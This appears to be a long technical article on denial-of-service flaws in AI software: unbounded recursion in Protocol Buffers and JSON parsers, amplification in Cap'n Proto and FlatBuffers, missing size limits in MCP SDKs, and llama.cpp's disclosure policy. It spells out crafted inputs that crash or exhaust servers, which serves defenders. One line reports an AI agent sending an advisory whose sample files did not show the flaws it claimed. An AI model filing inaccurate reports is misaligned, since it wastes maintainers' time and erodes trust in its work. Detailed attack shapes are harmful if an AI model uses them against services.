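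Reading the file exceeds Python's limit of about 1,000 nested calls and raises a RecursionError, which a service that inspects uploaded models can catch. The template parser is native code, so its stack overflow kills the whole process. Another report on Hugging Face recommends that the Python reader reject nested arrays, as the C++ loader does. This would remove the recursion, so the reader would not need a depth limit.

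### Parsing without recursion

A parser can avoid the call stack by keeping its own list of unfinished objects on the heap. To read nested JSON arrays, it repeats these steps:

1. At an opening bracket, it creates an array, places it inside the last array on the list, if there is one, and adds it to the end of the list.
2. At a number, it adds the number to the last array on the list.
3. At a closing bracket, it removes the last array from the list.

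For `[[7]]`, the list grows to two entries and then shrinks to none. Pickle deserialisers work in a similar way.

The heap is usually far larger than the stack, but it can still run out. If each open array takes 64 bytes, 100 MB of opening brackets needs 6.4 GB. The program can also overflow the call stack later if it uses a recursive function to print, copy or delete the finished object. An iterative parser should therefore limit the length of its list in step 1.

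### Protocol Buffers in AI software

Protocol Buffers is a binary format from Google. Developers describe their message types in a schema, and a compiler generates the code that reads and writes them. ONNX, a common format for moving models between frameworks, stores a model as a Protocol Buffers message. gRPC, a framework for calls between servers, normally uses Protocol Buffers for requests and responses. Inference servers such as NVIDIA's Triton accept requests over gRPC.

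Protocol Buffers encodes a nested message as a field with a declared length. In the four bytes `0A 02 0A 00`, the first `0A` identifies field 1 and `02` gives its length. The last two bytes are that field's contents, which are another field 1 with a length of zero. If a message type can contain itself, a sender can keep nesting messages this way, and each level adds two to four bytes if the whole message is under 2 MB.

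ONNX needs some nesting because a graph contains nodes, a node contains attributes, and an attribute of an "If" node can contain another graph. Each nested "If" therefore adds three levels. A limit of 100 levels allows about 32 nested "If" nodes, far more than an ordinary model uses.

Google's C++ and Java libraries for Protocol Buffers limit nesting to 100 levels by default. The Go library's default was 10,000, according to Go's *all*, the commit that introduced the limit. Go can allow deeper nesting because its stacks grow as needed. Ruby's default was 64 in an older version, according to GitHub's *Message.decode/encode*. With these defaults, a message with 5,000 levels could pass through a Go service and then fail in a C++ service behind it.

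Some implementations did not enforce a nesting limit. The Elixir decoder had none until its developers set a default of 100, as Miggo's *CVE-2026-54451* describes. The PHP library had a limit that didn't work, and NewReleases' *Protocol Buffers v33.6* lists the fix.

### CVE-2025-4565: a decoder without a limit

The Python library can decode binary messages with fast C code or pure Python. Alexis Challande of Trail of Bits found that the pure-Python decoder had no recursion limit. OSV's *GHSA-8qvm-5x2c-j2w7* (2025) lists nested messages, nested groups and a series of group start tags as ways to exhaust Python's recursion limit. A group is an older kind of nested message with start and end tags instead of a length.

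A start tag can be a single byte, and the sender can omit the end tags. The current decoder makes two function calls for each level of an unknown group, so about 500 bytes of start tags would reach Python's recursion limit if the decoder had no limit of its own.

According to Docker's *CVE-2025-4565*, the standard packages for CPython don't use the pure-Python decoder by default, so most installations were not exposed. CIRCL's *GHSA-8qvm-5x2c-j2w7* (2025) gives the fixed versions as 4.25.8, 5.29.5 and 6.31.1. NewReleases' *Protocol Buffers v25.5* lists a new recursion check for unknown fields in Java, probably because Java had an earlier flaw of the same kind.

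The repaired Python decoder passes the current depth from one function to the next as an argument. In SUSE's copy of the patch, the decoder adds one at each start tag and raises an error when the depth reaches the limit, which is 100 by default. But the argument is optional and defaults to zero, so if one function calls another without passing the depth, the count restarts.

In *Python*, an issue on the project's tracker, 0Zeta reported that this happened in two places, one of which was the code for map fields that contain messages. Each nested map resets the depth count, so the limit never applies. 0Zeta's tests with 3,000 levels of nesting caused a RecursionError even with the limit set to 50.

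The other was MessageSet, an older type of container. Good First Issue's *Recursion Depth Limit* (2026) describes another reset of the depth count in MessageSet, for unknown items. This one is less serious because the count restarts only once on the way down, allowing about 200 levels instead of 100. The reporter demonstrated a crash using a simulated call, with Python's own recursion limit lowered to 150. At two calls per level, 200 levels need about 400 calls, well below Python's normal limit of 1,000.

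Making the depth a required argument would prevent this kind of mistake, because Python would raise an error as soon as a test ran a call that left it out.

### CVE-2026-0994: a path without a count

The Python library can also build messages from JSON data with `ParseDict`, whose `max_recursion_depth` setting defaults to 100. The JSON code runs in Python even when the C decoder handles binary messages, so the next flaw affected more installations.

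It concerned *Any*, a message type that can contain a message of any other type, including another Any. In JSON, the key `@type` names the type of the contained message. For an inner Any, the content follows under `value`. The older copy of the code in Flutter's *json format* handles nested Any messages as follows:

1. `ConvertMessage` adds one to a counter and compares it with the limit.
2. If the message is an Any, `ConvertMessage` calls `_ConvertAnyMessage`.
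3. `_ConvertAnyMessage` looks up the type of the contained message. If this is another Any, the function calls itself through a helper, without going back to `ConvertMessage`.

Only `ConvertMessage` changes the counter, so it stays at 1 however deep the message is. The patch, aviralgarg05 (2026), in *Fix Any recursion depth bypass in Python json_format.ParseDict*, makes step 3 call `ConvertMessage` instead. One of its tests sets the limit to 5 and nests an empty Any inside five others:

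| Message | Counter before the repair | Counter after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost Any | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 |
| Fifth | 1 | 5 |
| Sixth, empty | 1 | 6, which raises a ParseError |

The code raises an error only when the depth is greater than the limit, although a comment in the patch states that a depth equal to the limit raises one. The test still passes because the empty message at the centre also counts as a level.

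Before the fix, a message of 60 KB or less could exhaust Python's recursion limit, because each nesting level takes about 60 bytes in this test's notation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0994* (2026) lists 5.29.6 and 6.33.5 as the fixed versions.

NVD's *CVE-2026-0994 Detail* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.2, and GitLab lists 8.6. Both are high for an exception that the caller can catch. A program that catches only the library's ParseError will miss the RecursionError, but most web frameworks would then return an error for that one request and continue to serve others. The scores fit better if nothing catches the exception and the program exits.

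### Struct, FieldMask and other gaps

The fix for Any was also incomplete. In *Incomplete fix for CVE-2026-0994*, geoo115 reported that version 6.33.5 still did not apply the limit to Struct, Value and ListValue, the types that represent arbitrary JSON. The functions for these types call one another directly in the older code too, and aviralgarg05's patch does not change them.

With the limit set to 10, geoo115's test parsed 100 levels without an error but raised a RecursionError at 500. A failure at 500 is plausible because each level takes two function calls. The report lists the 500-level message as about 2 KB, but with the key "level" it would be closer to 5 KB. Nested lists take only two bytes per level, or 1 KB for 500 levels.

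geoo115 suggests lowering Python's recursion limit temporarily as a workaround. All threads share that limit, so this could make unrelated requests fail, and two threads could restore it in the wrong order, as with vLLM's switch for tensor checks. Catching the RecursionError would be enough.

NewReleases' *Protocol Buffers v35.0* lists "recursion guards" for nested messages in Python, but does not name the message types. The same release added an optional nesting limit to the text-format reader, which previously had none. A later commit in Flutter's copy of the project's history sets that limit to 100 by default.

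Some nesting appears only after parsing. A *FieldMask* lists the fields that a request wants to read or change, with dots between the levels, as in `user.address.city`. The parser treats each path as an ordinary string, so the dots don't count toward its nesting limit. VenkatKwest reported in *Unbounded Recursion Depth Limit Bypass in Protobuf FieldMask (Python)* that the library's functions for combining masks turn each path into a tree and walk it recursively. A path with 1,500 one-letter parts takes only 3 KB and exceeds Python's recursion limit. The functions that build the tree need their own depth limit, because the parser has no information about which strings a program will later treat as paths.

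### Small messages that take long to read

A Protocol Buffers message stores the bytes of each child inside its parent, so every byte has one place in the tree and the message's length limits how much data a program finds. Programs can read Cap'n Proto and FlatBuffers messages from the received bytes without first decoding the whole message. Objects in these two formats refer to each other by position, and several references can lead to the same object.

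Suppose a Cap'n Proto message has ten lists, and each contains ten pointers to the next, except that the pointers in the last are empty. A pointer takes eight bytes, so the lists take 800 bytes. A program that follows every pointer opens

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 lists

and reads about 89 GB. A depth limit does not help, because the message has only ten levels.

Cap'n Proto therefore has two limits. The default nesting limit is 64, which also stops a program from following a cycle of pointers forever. The default *traversal limit* is 8,388,608 words of eight bytes, or 64 MiB. Whenever a program opens a list or a structure, the library counts its size toward this limit, even if the program has opened the same object before. Each list in the example takes up ten words, so the library raises an error after about 839,000 lists, less than 0.1% of the total.

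The budget doesn't depend on the message's size, so an 800-byte message can still make a program read 64 MiB, about 84,000 times the size of the message. This is tolerable because reading 64 MiB normally takes a fraction of a second. A bigger drawback is that legitimate programs can exhaust the budget by opening the same object repeatedly or by reading a message larger than 64 MiB, and their developers then have to raise it.

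Some list elements take no bytes, so counting bytes did not at first limit how many of them a program would read. In 2015, Cap'n Proto's developers fixed CVE-2015-2312, in which a message of about 16 bytes could declare a list of 536,870,911 empty structures. A program that looped over them would use almost none of its limit. The library now counts each empty element as one word, so a list of this length exceeds the default limit as soon as the program opens it.

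### Verifying a FlatBuffers model

Google's FlatBuffers has a separate *verifier*, which a program runs once before it uses a message. The verifier checks that every reference points inside the buffer and that every object fits there. By default, it accepts at most 64 levels of nesting and 1,000,000 *tables*, FlatBuffers' main type of object. It counts a table again each time a reference leads to it, so it would stop early in a FlatBuffers version of the ten-list example. References between tables can only point forward, so they cannot form a loop.

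TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, stores models for phones and small devices as FlatBuffers. These defaults suit its models well. They have fewer than ten levels of tables, because one part of a model refers to another by number instead of containing it. Even a model with several thousand operations normally needs only tens of thousands of tables. However, the library's `BuildFromFile` function builds a model without verifying the file first, so developers who load files from untrusted sources need to use `VerifyAndBuildFromFile` instead.

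The FlatBuffers verifier does not limit what a program reads afterwards. For example, a file could contain one table with 1 MiB of weights and refer to it 900,000 times. At four bytes per reference, the file would be about 4.7 MB and within the verifier's table limit. TensorFlow Lite can use weights where they are in the file, so the repeated references would take little extra memory. A conversion tool that copied the weights for each reference would need 944 GB. Cap'n Proto keeps counting the data a program reads, so its budget would stop such a tool after about 64 copies.

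### Depth limits for JSON

The JSON standard allows parsers to limit nesting but does not recommend a number. A depth limit also leaves the length of a message unrestricted, which is a separate problem for agent protocols. Common parsers have very different defaults:

| Parser | Language | Default depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| System.Text.Json | C# | 64 |
| json | Ruby | 100 |
| serde_json, which the safetensors reader uses | Rust | 128 |
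| json_decode | PHP | 512 |
| cJSON | C | 1,000 |
| Jackson, since version 2.15 | Java | 1,000 |
| simdjson | C++ | 1,024 |
| orjson, when reading | Python | 1,024 |
| encoding/json | Go | 10,000 |
| json | Python | None of its own; depends on Python's recursion checks |
| nlohmann/json | C++ | None; parses without recursion |

All the fixed limits are far above what ordinary data needs. A service that forwards JSON to other programs should use the lowest of their limits, or it will accept messages that some of them reject.

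A nesting limit on reading doesn't protect the code that writes data out. orjson is a JSON library for Python, written in Rust. Its `loads` rejects deeply nested text, but its `dumps`, which turns Python objects into JSON, did not limit recursion. Snyk's *Uncontrolled Recursion Affecting orjson package, versions [3.10.6,3.11.6)* (2026) reports that a deeply nested object causes a core dump. As with llama.cpp's template parser, the recursion happens in native code, so the whole process ends.

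This is CVE-2025-67221. Because orjson's own reader stops at 1,024 levels, an attacker cannot supply the nested object through it if the program passes the result on unchanged. The object has to come from code that adds nesting itself or from another deserialiser, such as pickle, which can build a very deep list. The score of 7.5 in OSV's *CVE-2025-67221* (2026) is based on an easy attack over the network, which is realistic only for programs where an attacker can supply the object in one of these ways.

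OSV's record lists orjson versions up to 3.11.4 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-67221* (2026) lists everything before 3.11.6. Installing 3.11.6 or later is safe under both accounts. The library is common in AI software. A dependency update on SemanticDiff changes orjson in many packages of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, and one of those packages also uses Protocol Buffers.

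The Protocol Buffers Python code for writing JSON had the same gap. According to Flutter's copy of the Protocol Buffers history, the project's developers have added a default nesting limit of 100 there. They also fixed the C code that writes MessageSet items, where deep or circular data could overflow the native stack.

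## Model Context Protocol: messages without a size limit

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, sets no maximum message length, so any limit has to come from the software library that implements it. Several had no working limit, so a single long message could exhaust the memory of the program reading it.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. A *client*, which is part of an AI application such as a coding assistant, sends requests to a *server*, which offers tools such as a database search or a weather forecast. Most developers use a software development kit (SDK) to handle the messages. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 revision, reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main SDKs. A missing check in one of them can therefore affect many programs.

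### JSON-RPC and the two transports

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling functions in another program with JSON text. A request contains an ID, the name of a method and its parameters. The response repeats the ID and contains either a result or an error with a numeric code. This 220-byte request asks a weather tool about Oslo:

`{"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"tools/call","id":7,"params":{"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{},"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28"},"name":"forecast","arguments":{"location":"Oslo"}}}`

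MCP defines two standard ways to carry such messages, called *transports*. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the one for local tools. The client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. Each message is one line of text, ending in a newline.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a client using remote tools sends every message as the body of an HTTP POST request. The server replies with a single JSON object or with *server-sent events* (SSE), a stream of text that can deliver several messages before it closes. A blank line marks the end of each event.

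Neither document sets a maximum size for a line, a request body or an event. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) does mention size limits for the icons that servers supply for their tools and for any schemas that a program fetches from the network.

### One tool call, from bytes to object

A server that receives the weather request over HTTP can check it at several points:

| Step | What the server now has | What it can check |
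|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the HTTP headers | A few short lines of text | Credentials, stated body length and, before July 2026, the session ID |
| 2. Read the body | 220 bytes | Actual size |
| 3. Parse the JSON | Nested objects | Syntax and depth |
| 4. Validate the message | A request with a known method | Required fields, and whether the headers match the body |
| 5. Validate the arguments | A tool and its inputs | Whether they fit the tool's *schema*, which might require `location` to be text |
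| 6. Run the tool | A result | |

A size limit at step 2 protects all the later steps. The same limit at step 4 would come too late, because the server would already have stored and parsed the whole message.

Since July 2026 the HTTP headers also repeat the method and the tool's name, so a gateway in front of the server can refuse a request without parsing the JSON. A sender could exploit this possible parser differential by naming a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body, so the specification requires servers to reject any request whose headers and body don't match.

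### The Ruby SDK: reading everything first

The official Ruby SDK performed steps 2 and 3 before checking the session, with no size limit at either step (CVE-2026-67432). It also ignored the stated body length and did not use a streaming parser, which would have processed the text piece by piece (GitLab, *CVE-2026-67432*, 2026).

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-67432* describes a test in which a 512 MB request raised the memory of a worker, one of the server's processes, from 44 MB to 1.66 GB. SecureLayer7 calls this an amplification of about 37, but that figure compares the final memory with the memory of the idle worker. The amplification factor for the bytes sent is much lower:

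(1,660 − 44) ÷ 512 ≈ 3.2

An attacker therefore has to send hundreds of megabytes, whereas 18 bytes were enough to make the GGML server reserve 32 GiB. SecureLayer7 states that one such request kills a worker with a 2 GB limit, but 1.66 GB is below that limit. At the measured ratio, the attacker would need to send about 620 MB to reach it.

SecureLayer7 partly blames a parser setting that turns every JSON key into a *symbol*, Ruby's type for names, but the test request had only five keys and one enormous string, so symbols cannot explain the growth. More likely, the worker held several copies of the string, one in the body text, one in the parsed object and perhaps one in the web server's buffer.

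Checking the session first would not have prevented the attack, because SecureLayer7's test used an `initialize` request. In earlier revisions of MCP, a client received its session ID in the reply to that request, so the server had to accept the request without an ID. The server also had to parse the body to see whether the method was `initialize`. The July 2026 revision removed sessions and `initialize`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

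Version 0.23.0 of the Ruby SDK rejects bodies over 4 MiB by default, before parsing them. It also limits JSON nesting to 64 levels, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-67432*.

Neither limit would stop an attack that uses many small requests. GitLab's *CVE-2026-67430* (2026) reports that the Ruby server by default kept each session until the client deleted it. An attacker could therefore fill the server's memory by opening sessions and disconnecting. To prevent this, a server has to expire old sessions or limit their number.

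### mcp-framework: a limit that the code ignored

mcp-framework, a separate TypeScript library for building MCP servers, had a setting called `maxMessageSize` with a default of 4 MB. The function that read request bodies never used it (CVE-2026-39313). An operator who lowered the setting would have received no error and no protection.

OSV's *GHSA-353c-v8x9-v7c3* (2026) includes five tests in which a 50 MB request raised memory use by 14 to 197 MB. The range is probably due to when Node.js, the JavaScript runtime, last freed unused memory. The largest increase was only about four times the size of the request, and none of the requests crashed the server.

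The advisory's claim that one large request can crash the process is still plausible. The function appends each piece of the body to a string, and recent versions of Node.js limit strings to about 537 million characters. Appending beyond that limit throws an error. The function catches only JSON parsing errors, so this one would normally end the process even if the machine has plenty of free memory.

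Version 0.2.22 fixed the flaw. The reporter had suggested counting the bytes as they arrive and closing the connection at the limit. A test that sent a body one byte over the limit would have caught the original mistake.

A 2025 copy of the official TypeScript SDK, Glama's *streamableHttp.ts*, also sets a 4 MB maximum for HTTP messages. *server* (TheodorNEngoy, 2026) proposed a default limit of 1 MB for the Python SDK, which the server would enforce while reading. A maintainer closed the proposal three days later because contributors have to open an issue first, and did not comment on the limit.

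### The PHP client: waiting for a blank line

Clients can run out of memory too. DevGuard's *GHSA-7m52-jw36-44r3* (2026) reproduces the advisory for CVE-2026-53965, a flaw in the official PHP SDK. Its client read an SSE reply as follows:

1. It read up to 4,096 bytes and added them to a buffer.
2. It searched the buffer for two newlines in a row, which mark the end of an event.
3. If it found them, it removed the event from the buffer, processed it and searched again.
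4. It returned to step 1.

If the server never sends a blank line (two newlines in a row), the buffer grows until the client runs out of memory. When the reporter, tonghuaroot, sent 1,000 normal events, the client's memory stayed at 2 MB. With a 400 MB stream that contained no blank line and a PHP memory limit of 256 MB, the client crashed when its buffer reached about 252 MB.

The attack also wastes processor time. Step 2 searches the entire buffer each time, although only the last 4,096 bytes are new. By the time the buffer reaches 252 MB, the client has searched it about 64,500 times and scanned about 8.5 TB in total. At 10 GB per second, that takes around 14 minutes.

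According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53965*, version 0.7.1 abandons the stream if the buffer would exceed 8 MiB. That limit also caps the repeated searches at about 8.6 GB per event, or roughly one second of work. Starting each search just before the new data would avoid nearly all of this repeated work.

The code in the advisory has two further problems, and the reporter's suggested repair fixes neither. First, the SSE standard also allows lines to end with a carriage return followed by a newline. A blank line in that style does not produce two newlines in a row, so even an honest server that used it would fill the buffer, and the client would never process its events. Second, the code treats the stream as finished only if the buffer is empty. If a server closes the connection in the middle of an event, the client may keep waiting for text that cannot arrive.

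DevGuard lists a severity score of 8.7, while OSV's *CVE-2026-53965* (2026) gives 6.9. The lower score assumes that a user has to take part in the attack. This is more realistic, because someone normally has to connect the client to the hostile server. An attacker who can alter a legitimate server's traffic on an unencrypted connection could also send the endless event.

### Endless lines in local transports

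The same mistake affected the stdio transport, where the reader waits for a newline. GitLab's *CVE-2026-63119* (2026) describes it in the Ruby SDK's client and server, and lists advisories for the same type of flaw in the Kotlin, TypeScript and Python SDKs. A developer can therefore limit message size in one transport and forget the other.

In the Kotlin SDK, incoming data also passed through a queue with no maximum length, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53937* (2026). Data could build up in the queue whenever it arrived faster than the program could process it, so capping the line buffer alone would not have been enough. Version 0.13.0 fixed the flaw.

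These flaws are usually less serious than those in the HTTP transport. Mondoo's *GHSA-h669-8m4g-r2hc* points out that the program connected to a stdio server is normally a trusted parent process. A malicious local server could crash its client, but it already runs on the user's machine and can often do worse. Lutra Security's record still calls the Kotlin flaw a remote attack because some programs forward data from the network to a server's standard input.

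A better reason to limit line length is to guard against accidents, since a harmless local server may fetch a very large web page or log file and return it as a single line.

### The Python SDK: an error that stopped the server

A short message could disable a server that used the official Python SDK. NVD's *CVE-2025-53366 Detail* (2025) reports that a malformed request could raise an unhandled exception in the SDK. The server then returned HTTP 500 errors until someone restarted it.

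Miggo's *CVE-2025-53366* traces the problem to the loop that receives messages. The loop converted each message into a Python object, and the validation library raised an exception if a field was missing or had the wrong type. For example, a `tools/call` request without a tool name is valid JSON but does not match the type for tool calls. Nothing in the loop caught the exception, so one bad message ended the loop and later messages went unread.

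Version 1.9.4 catches the exception and returns a JSON-RPC error to the sender. Before this fix, the SDK validated messages correctly but treated an invalid one as an unexpected failure. The process could keep running while every request failed, so a supervisor that restarts only processes that have exited might not have helped. An automatic test call that expects a valid reply would detect the problem.

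OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1618* (2026) describes another unhandled exception in the same SDK. A client that had opened an HTTP session could trigger it and crash the server. The code therefore has to handle clients that disconnect while the server is writing its reply, as well as errors during validation.

### A safer order of work

A server can protect itself against oversized, slow and malformed requests if it processes each one in this order:

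1. Check the credentials and other headers, and reject a stated length above the limit.
2. Count the bytes while reading the body, and stop at the limit or when a deadline passes.
3. Parse the JSON with limits on depth and on the number of values.
4. Validate the message and then the tool's arguments, and return an ordinary error if either is invalid.
5. Run the tool.

*pmcp 2.8.0*, an independent Rust SDK whose source code is on Docs.rs, follows part of this order. It rejects bodies over 4 MB before parsing, then checks the arguments against a separate size limit before calling the tool.

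The stated length in step 1 comes from the HTTP header `Content-Length`, which lets a server refuse a 512 MB request without reading the body. But a sender can omit the header, because HTTP/1.1 also allows a body to arrive in *chunks*, each with its own length, with an empty chunk marking the end. The server doesn't know the total length until that last chunk arrives, so it can't enforce its limit by checking only the header.

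Compression causes a similar problem, because `Content-Length` gives the compressed size. If a server accepts compressed bodies, 4 MiB can unpack to about 4 GiB, so the server also has to count the output bytes as it decompresses. A `Content-Length` that is too low is less of a risk for memory, because an HTTP/1.1 server normally stops at the stated length and treats any remaining bytes as the start of another request.

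A size limit does not stop a client from sending very slowly. At one byte per minute, a 4 MiB body takes about eight years. A timeout that restarts whenever data arrives would never end this request, so the server needs a deadline for the whole body. It also needs a limit on simultaneous requests, because 1,000 unfinished bodies of nearly 4 MiB each take up about 4 GB.

Streams need different rules because MCP clients can deliberately keep them open for hours to receive notices of changes. The specification encourages servers to send occasional comment lines to keep the connection alive, and a client can disconnect if even these stop arriving. A client waiting for the result of a tool call should also set a deadline for the whole call, because a hostile server could send comments forever.

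Short JSON values can take up far more memory than their text. An empty list followed by a comma takes three bytes, but in Ruby each list needs at least 40 bytes, plus eight for the reference to it. A 4 MiB body can hold about 1.4 million empty lists, which would take at least 67 MB, 16 times the size of the body. One such request is harmless on most servers, but a hundred at once would need 6.7 GB. A parser can stop early if it counts values as it creates them.

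**Schemas.** Validation can be expensive too, and in MCP the schema may come from the other side. A server sends its clients a schema for each tool, which the clients may use to check arguments and results. Suppose a schema contains 30 definitions, and each one requires the value to match the next definition twice. The text takes about 2 KB, but a simple validator performs

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ = 1,073,741,823 checks

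The July 2026 revision lets tools use more of the JSON Schema language than before. It recommends limiting the resources that validation uses, for example by setting a maximum depth, a maximum number of subschemas or a time limit for each validation. The 30 definitions contain only about 90 subschemas, so they could pass a generous limit on either depth or number, but a time limit would stop their validation.

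**Clients.** A client should apply the same checks to replies, but a limit on total size does not suit every reply. In a proposal for the official Go SDK, pja-ant (2026) added an optional maximum for the bytes in a server's response. This works well for a single JSON object. An SSE reply, however, can contain thousands of small progress messages before the result, and together they could exceed the limit even if each is far below it. A limit on each event, as in the PHP repair, avoids this problem, provided the client discards events after processing them.

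### Agent2Agent and gRPC

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that AI agents could assign tasks to one another. Its messages can contain text, structured data and files. Agents can exchange them as JSON-RPC over HTTP, as plain HTTP requests with JSON, or through gRPC.

The choice affects which protections an agent has by default. gRPC puts five bytes before every message, one to indicate whether the message is compressed and four to give its length, so the receiving library can check the length against its limit before reserving any memory. By default, gRPC's main libraries reject incoming messages over 4 MiB.

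| Message | What marks its end | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| MCP over stdio | A newline | None in the specification |
| MCP request over HTTP | The stated length or an empty chunk | None in the specification; 4 MiB by default in the repaired Ruby SDK |
| MCP event in an SSE reply | A blank line | None in the specification; 8 MiB in the repaired PHP client |
| gRPC message | The length in front of it | 4 MiB by default in the main libraries |

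An agent that offers both gRPC and JSON-RPC may therefore reject a 100 MB message on one interface and accept it on the other. Over JSON-RPC, the limit depends on the A2A library and the web framework it runs on. Express, a common JavaScript framework, limits JSON bodies to 100 KB by default, but not every framework has a default limit.

A limit of 4 MiB can also be too low for legitimate files. JSON cannot hold raw bytes, so programs usually encode files as base64, which makes them a third larger. A 4 MiB JSON message can carry a file of just under 3 MiB, while a gRPC message of the same size can carry almost 4 MiB. For larger files, A2A lets the sender send a link instead. The receiver then also needs a size limit and a deadline for the download.

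## Who must prevent the crash: llama.cpp's security policy and isolating the loader

When a malformed input crashes a library, its developers can fix it or tell users to run the library where a crash does little harm. llama.cpp's developers do both, and in January 2026 they left more of the work to users.

### The policy before and after January 2026

Until then, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* did not list which parts of the code it covered. It asked people to report vulnerabilities privately through GitHub and to give the project's volunteers at least 90 days to work on a fix. Reporters could use AI to find flaws and write reports if they disclosed this and reviewed the result thoroughly by hand.

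On 11 January the developers merged two changes. ngxson (2026), in *security*, narrowed the definition of a vulnerability, and a follow-up the same day added exclusions for the server. Under llama.cpp's revised *Security Policy*, a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it is in one of four directories:

- `src`, the main library
- `ggml`, the tensor library, which includes the C++ GGUF loader
- `gguf-py`, the Python GGUF reader
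- `tools/server`, except for the web interface, experimental features, features unsuitable for untrusted environments, and bugs that can lead to denial of service

Problems elsewhere go to the public issue tracker. Each private report must include a working proof of concept, as a script or attached files. Reporters may use AI to help, but the developers do not accept reports written entirely by AI. The advisory that an AI agent sent to Openwall's mailing list in May would have failed both requirements. Its sample files did not demonstrate the flaws it described.

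The exclusion of denial of service applies only to the server. Applied to flaws of the kinds described earlier, the rules give these results:

| Flaw | Directory | Status under the January rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in a GGUF size calculation | `ggml` | Covered |
| Endless loop in the Python GGUF reader | `gguf-py` | Covered |
| Request that makes the server abort | `tools/server` | Excluded as denial of service |
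| Request that corrupts the server's memory | `tools/server` | Covered, unless it needs an excluded feature |
| Unlimited recursion in shared helper code | `common` | Not covered |

The last row can matter as much to a public server as the third. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17501* (2026) describes unlimited recursion in the helper code that converts JSON schemas to grammars and lists the flaw as remotely exploitable.

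Under both versions of the policy, users should also always run untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, and the topics in that part of the document do not count as vulnerabilities. Read literally, this would exclude every malicious model file. The developers have not applied it that strictly, and they published advisories for GGUF overflows both before and after the change. But someone who finds a file that only crashes the loader cannot tell from the policy whether the developers will treat the crash as a vulnerability.

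### The maintainers' reasons

In the discussion of the server exclusions, ngxson explained that some features, such as a planned link between the web interface and local MCP tools, were meant for people running the server on their own machine, much like a desktop application. ngxson didn't want people to report problems in these features as vulnerabilities, and thought the security programme should focus on servers open to a public network.

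This is a sensible reason to exclude local features, but it does not explain the exclusion of denial of service, which is a greater concern on a public server than on a laptop. The discussion gives no separate reason for that exclusion. The policy also advises against exposing the server to untrusted networks, so it offers limited support for that use. Another developer, ServeurpersoCom, argued that anyone who exposes the server should put established web-server software such as Nginx in front of it to handle passwords, encryption and rate limits.

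ServeurpersoCom had merged the first change quickly because it was "urgent", without explaining why. According to the policy, the maintainers are volunteers who work on a reasonable-effort basis and want more people to review private reports, so a shortage of reviewers is a likely reason. vLLM has a similar problem. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, Derek_OSTIF offered to help with an audit, and a maintainer replied that the project most needed people to help fix issues.

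Language models have increased the number of reports. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). A false report takes very little effort to generate, but a maintainer may need hours to trace the code and reject it. Requiring a working proof of concept moves some of that work back to the reporter, but it can also exclude real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as a race between two threads.

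### From private reports to public issues

By July 2026 llama.cpp had apparently closed its private channel for security reports. *llama.cpp / GGML — Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, the report on the 96-byte file that declares 2 TB, quotes project instructions to submit patches as public pull requests and a warning that emails "will be ignored". The reporter instead planned to use Huntr, a bug-bounty site that offered $1,500 for flaws in GGML.

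Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, also filed a public issue in July and cited the project's security instructions. This is weaker evidence, because the flaw was in the web interface and the January policy already sent such problems to the public tracker. Researchers from Cyera could still submit a private advisory in about April, so the change probably came between then and July. A reporter should now expect to file a public issue, or preferably a public patch, with no promise of a private review.

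Open-source developers disagree about whether this makes users safer. Bachmeyer (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that projects should refuse to keep flaws secret if a language model found them, because an attacker may already have found them with a similar model. But a contributor to oss-security (2026) objected when the cloud project OpenStack made their report public, and said they would not have reported the flaw if they had known it would be published. They also described using language models to search bug reports and code reviews for security details that engineers had revealed by mistake.

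Bachmeyer's argument is strongest for flaws that are easy to find. The reporter of the 96-byte file needed only 500 random trials to find the crash, so other people could easily have found it too, and a public patch can protect users sooner. Secrecy is more useful for a flaw that takes expert work to find and exploit, provided somebody repairs it in the meantime. Going public does not guarantee a repair either. When CVE-2026-17501 became public in late July, the pull request to fix the recursion had still not been accepted.

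Another message on oss-security (2026) passed on Anthropic's suggestions that maintainers use models too, to check reports, find duplicates and draft patches. A person still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

### Cyera's complaint

Tokarev and Itach, of Cyera, began reporting flaws to llama.cpp in July 2025. They complain that the developers closed several advisories without fixing the flaws described in them, but they do not give the developers' reasons. Their complaint is more convincing for some flaws than for others.

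Their first report, on 13 July 2025, described an integer overflow in a function that reserves space for a batch of tokens. The developers closed it without a fix on 5 January 2026, after 176 days, nearly twice the 90 days they ask for. The overflow depends on a number that the calling program supplies. The function is in the main library, so checking the number there would protect every caller, though one could argue that callers should check it themselves.

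The developers received reports about the Android sample code on 7 January 2026 and closed them the same day. Closing them was reasonable, since the developers had replaced that code three weeks earlier. However, Tokarev and Itach consider the flaw only partly fixed because the replacement's C++ code still lacks locks.

Their case is strongest for a flaw in the server's option to unload an idle model. If the server unloads the model while a request is in progress, the request can use memory that the server has released. In about one attempt in 100, Tokarev and Itach made the server read from an address they had chosen. They did not manage to run their own code on the server, but the flaw is still memory corruption, which the January policy covers unless the developers class the option as experimental. The developers closed the advisory around May, again without a fix.

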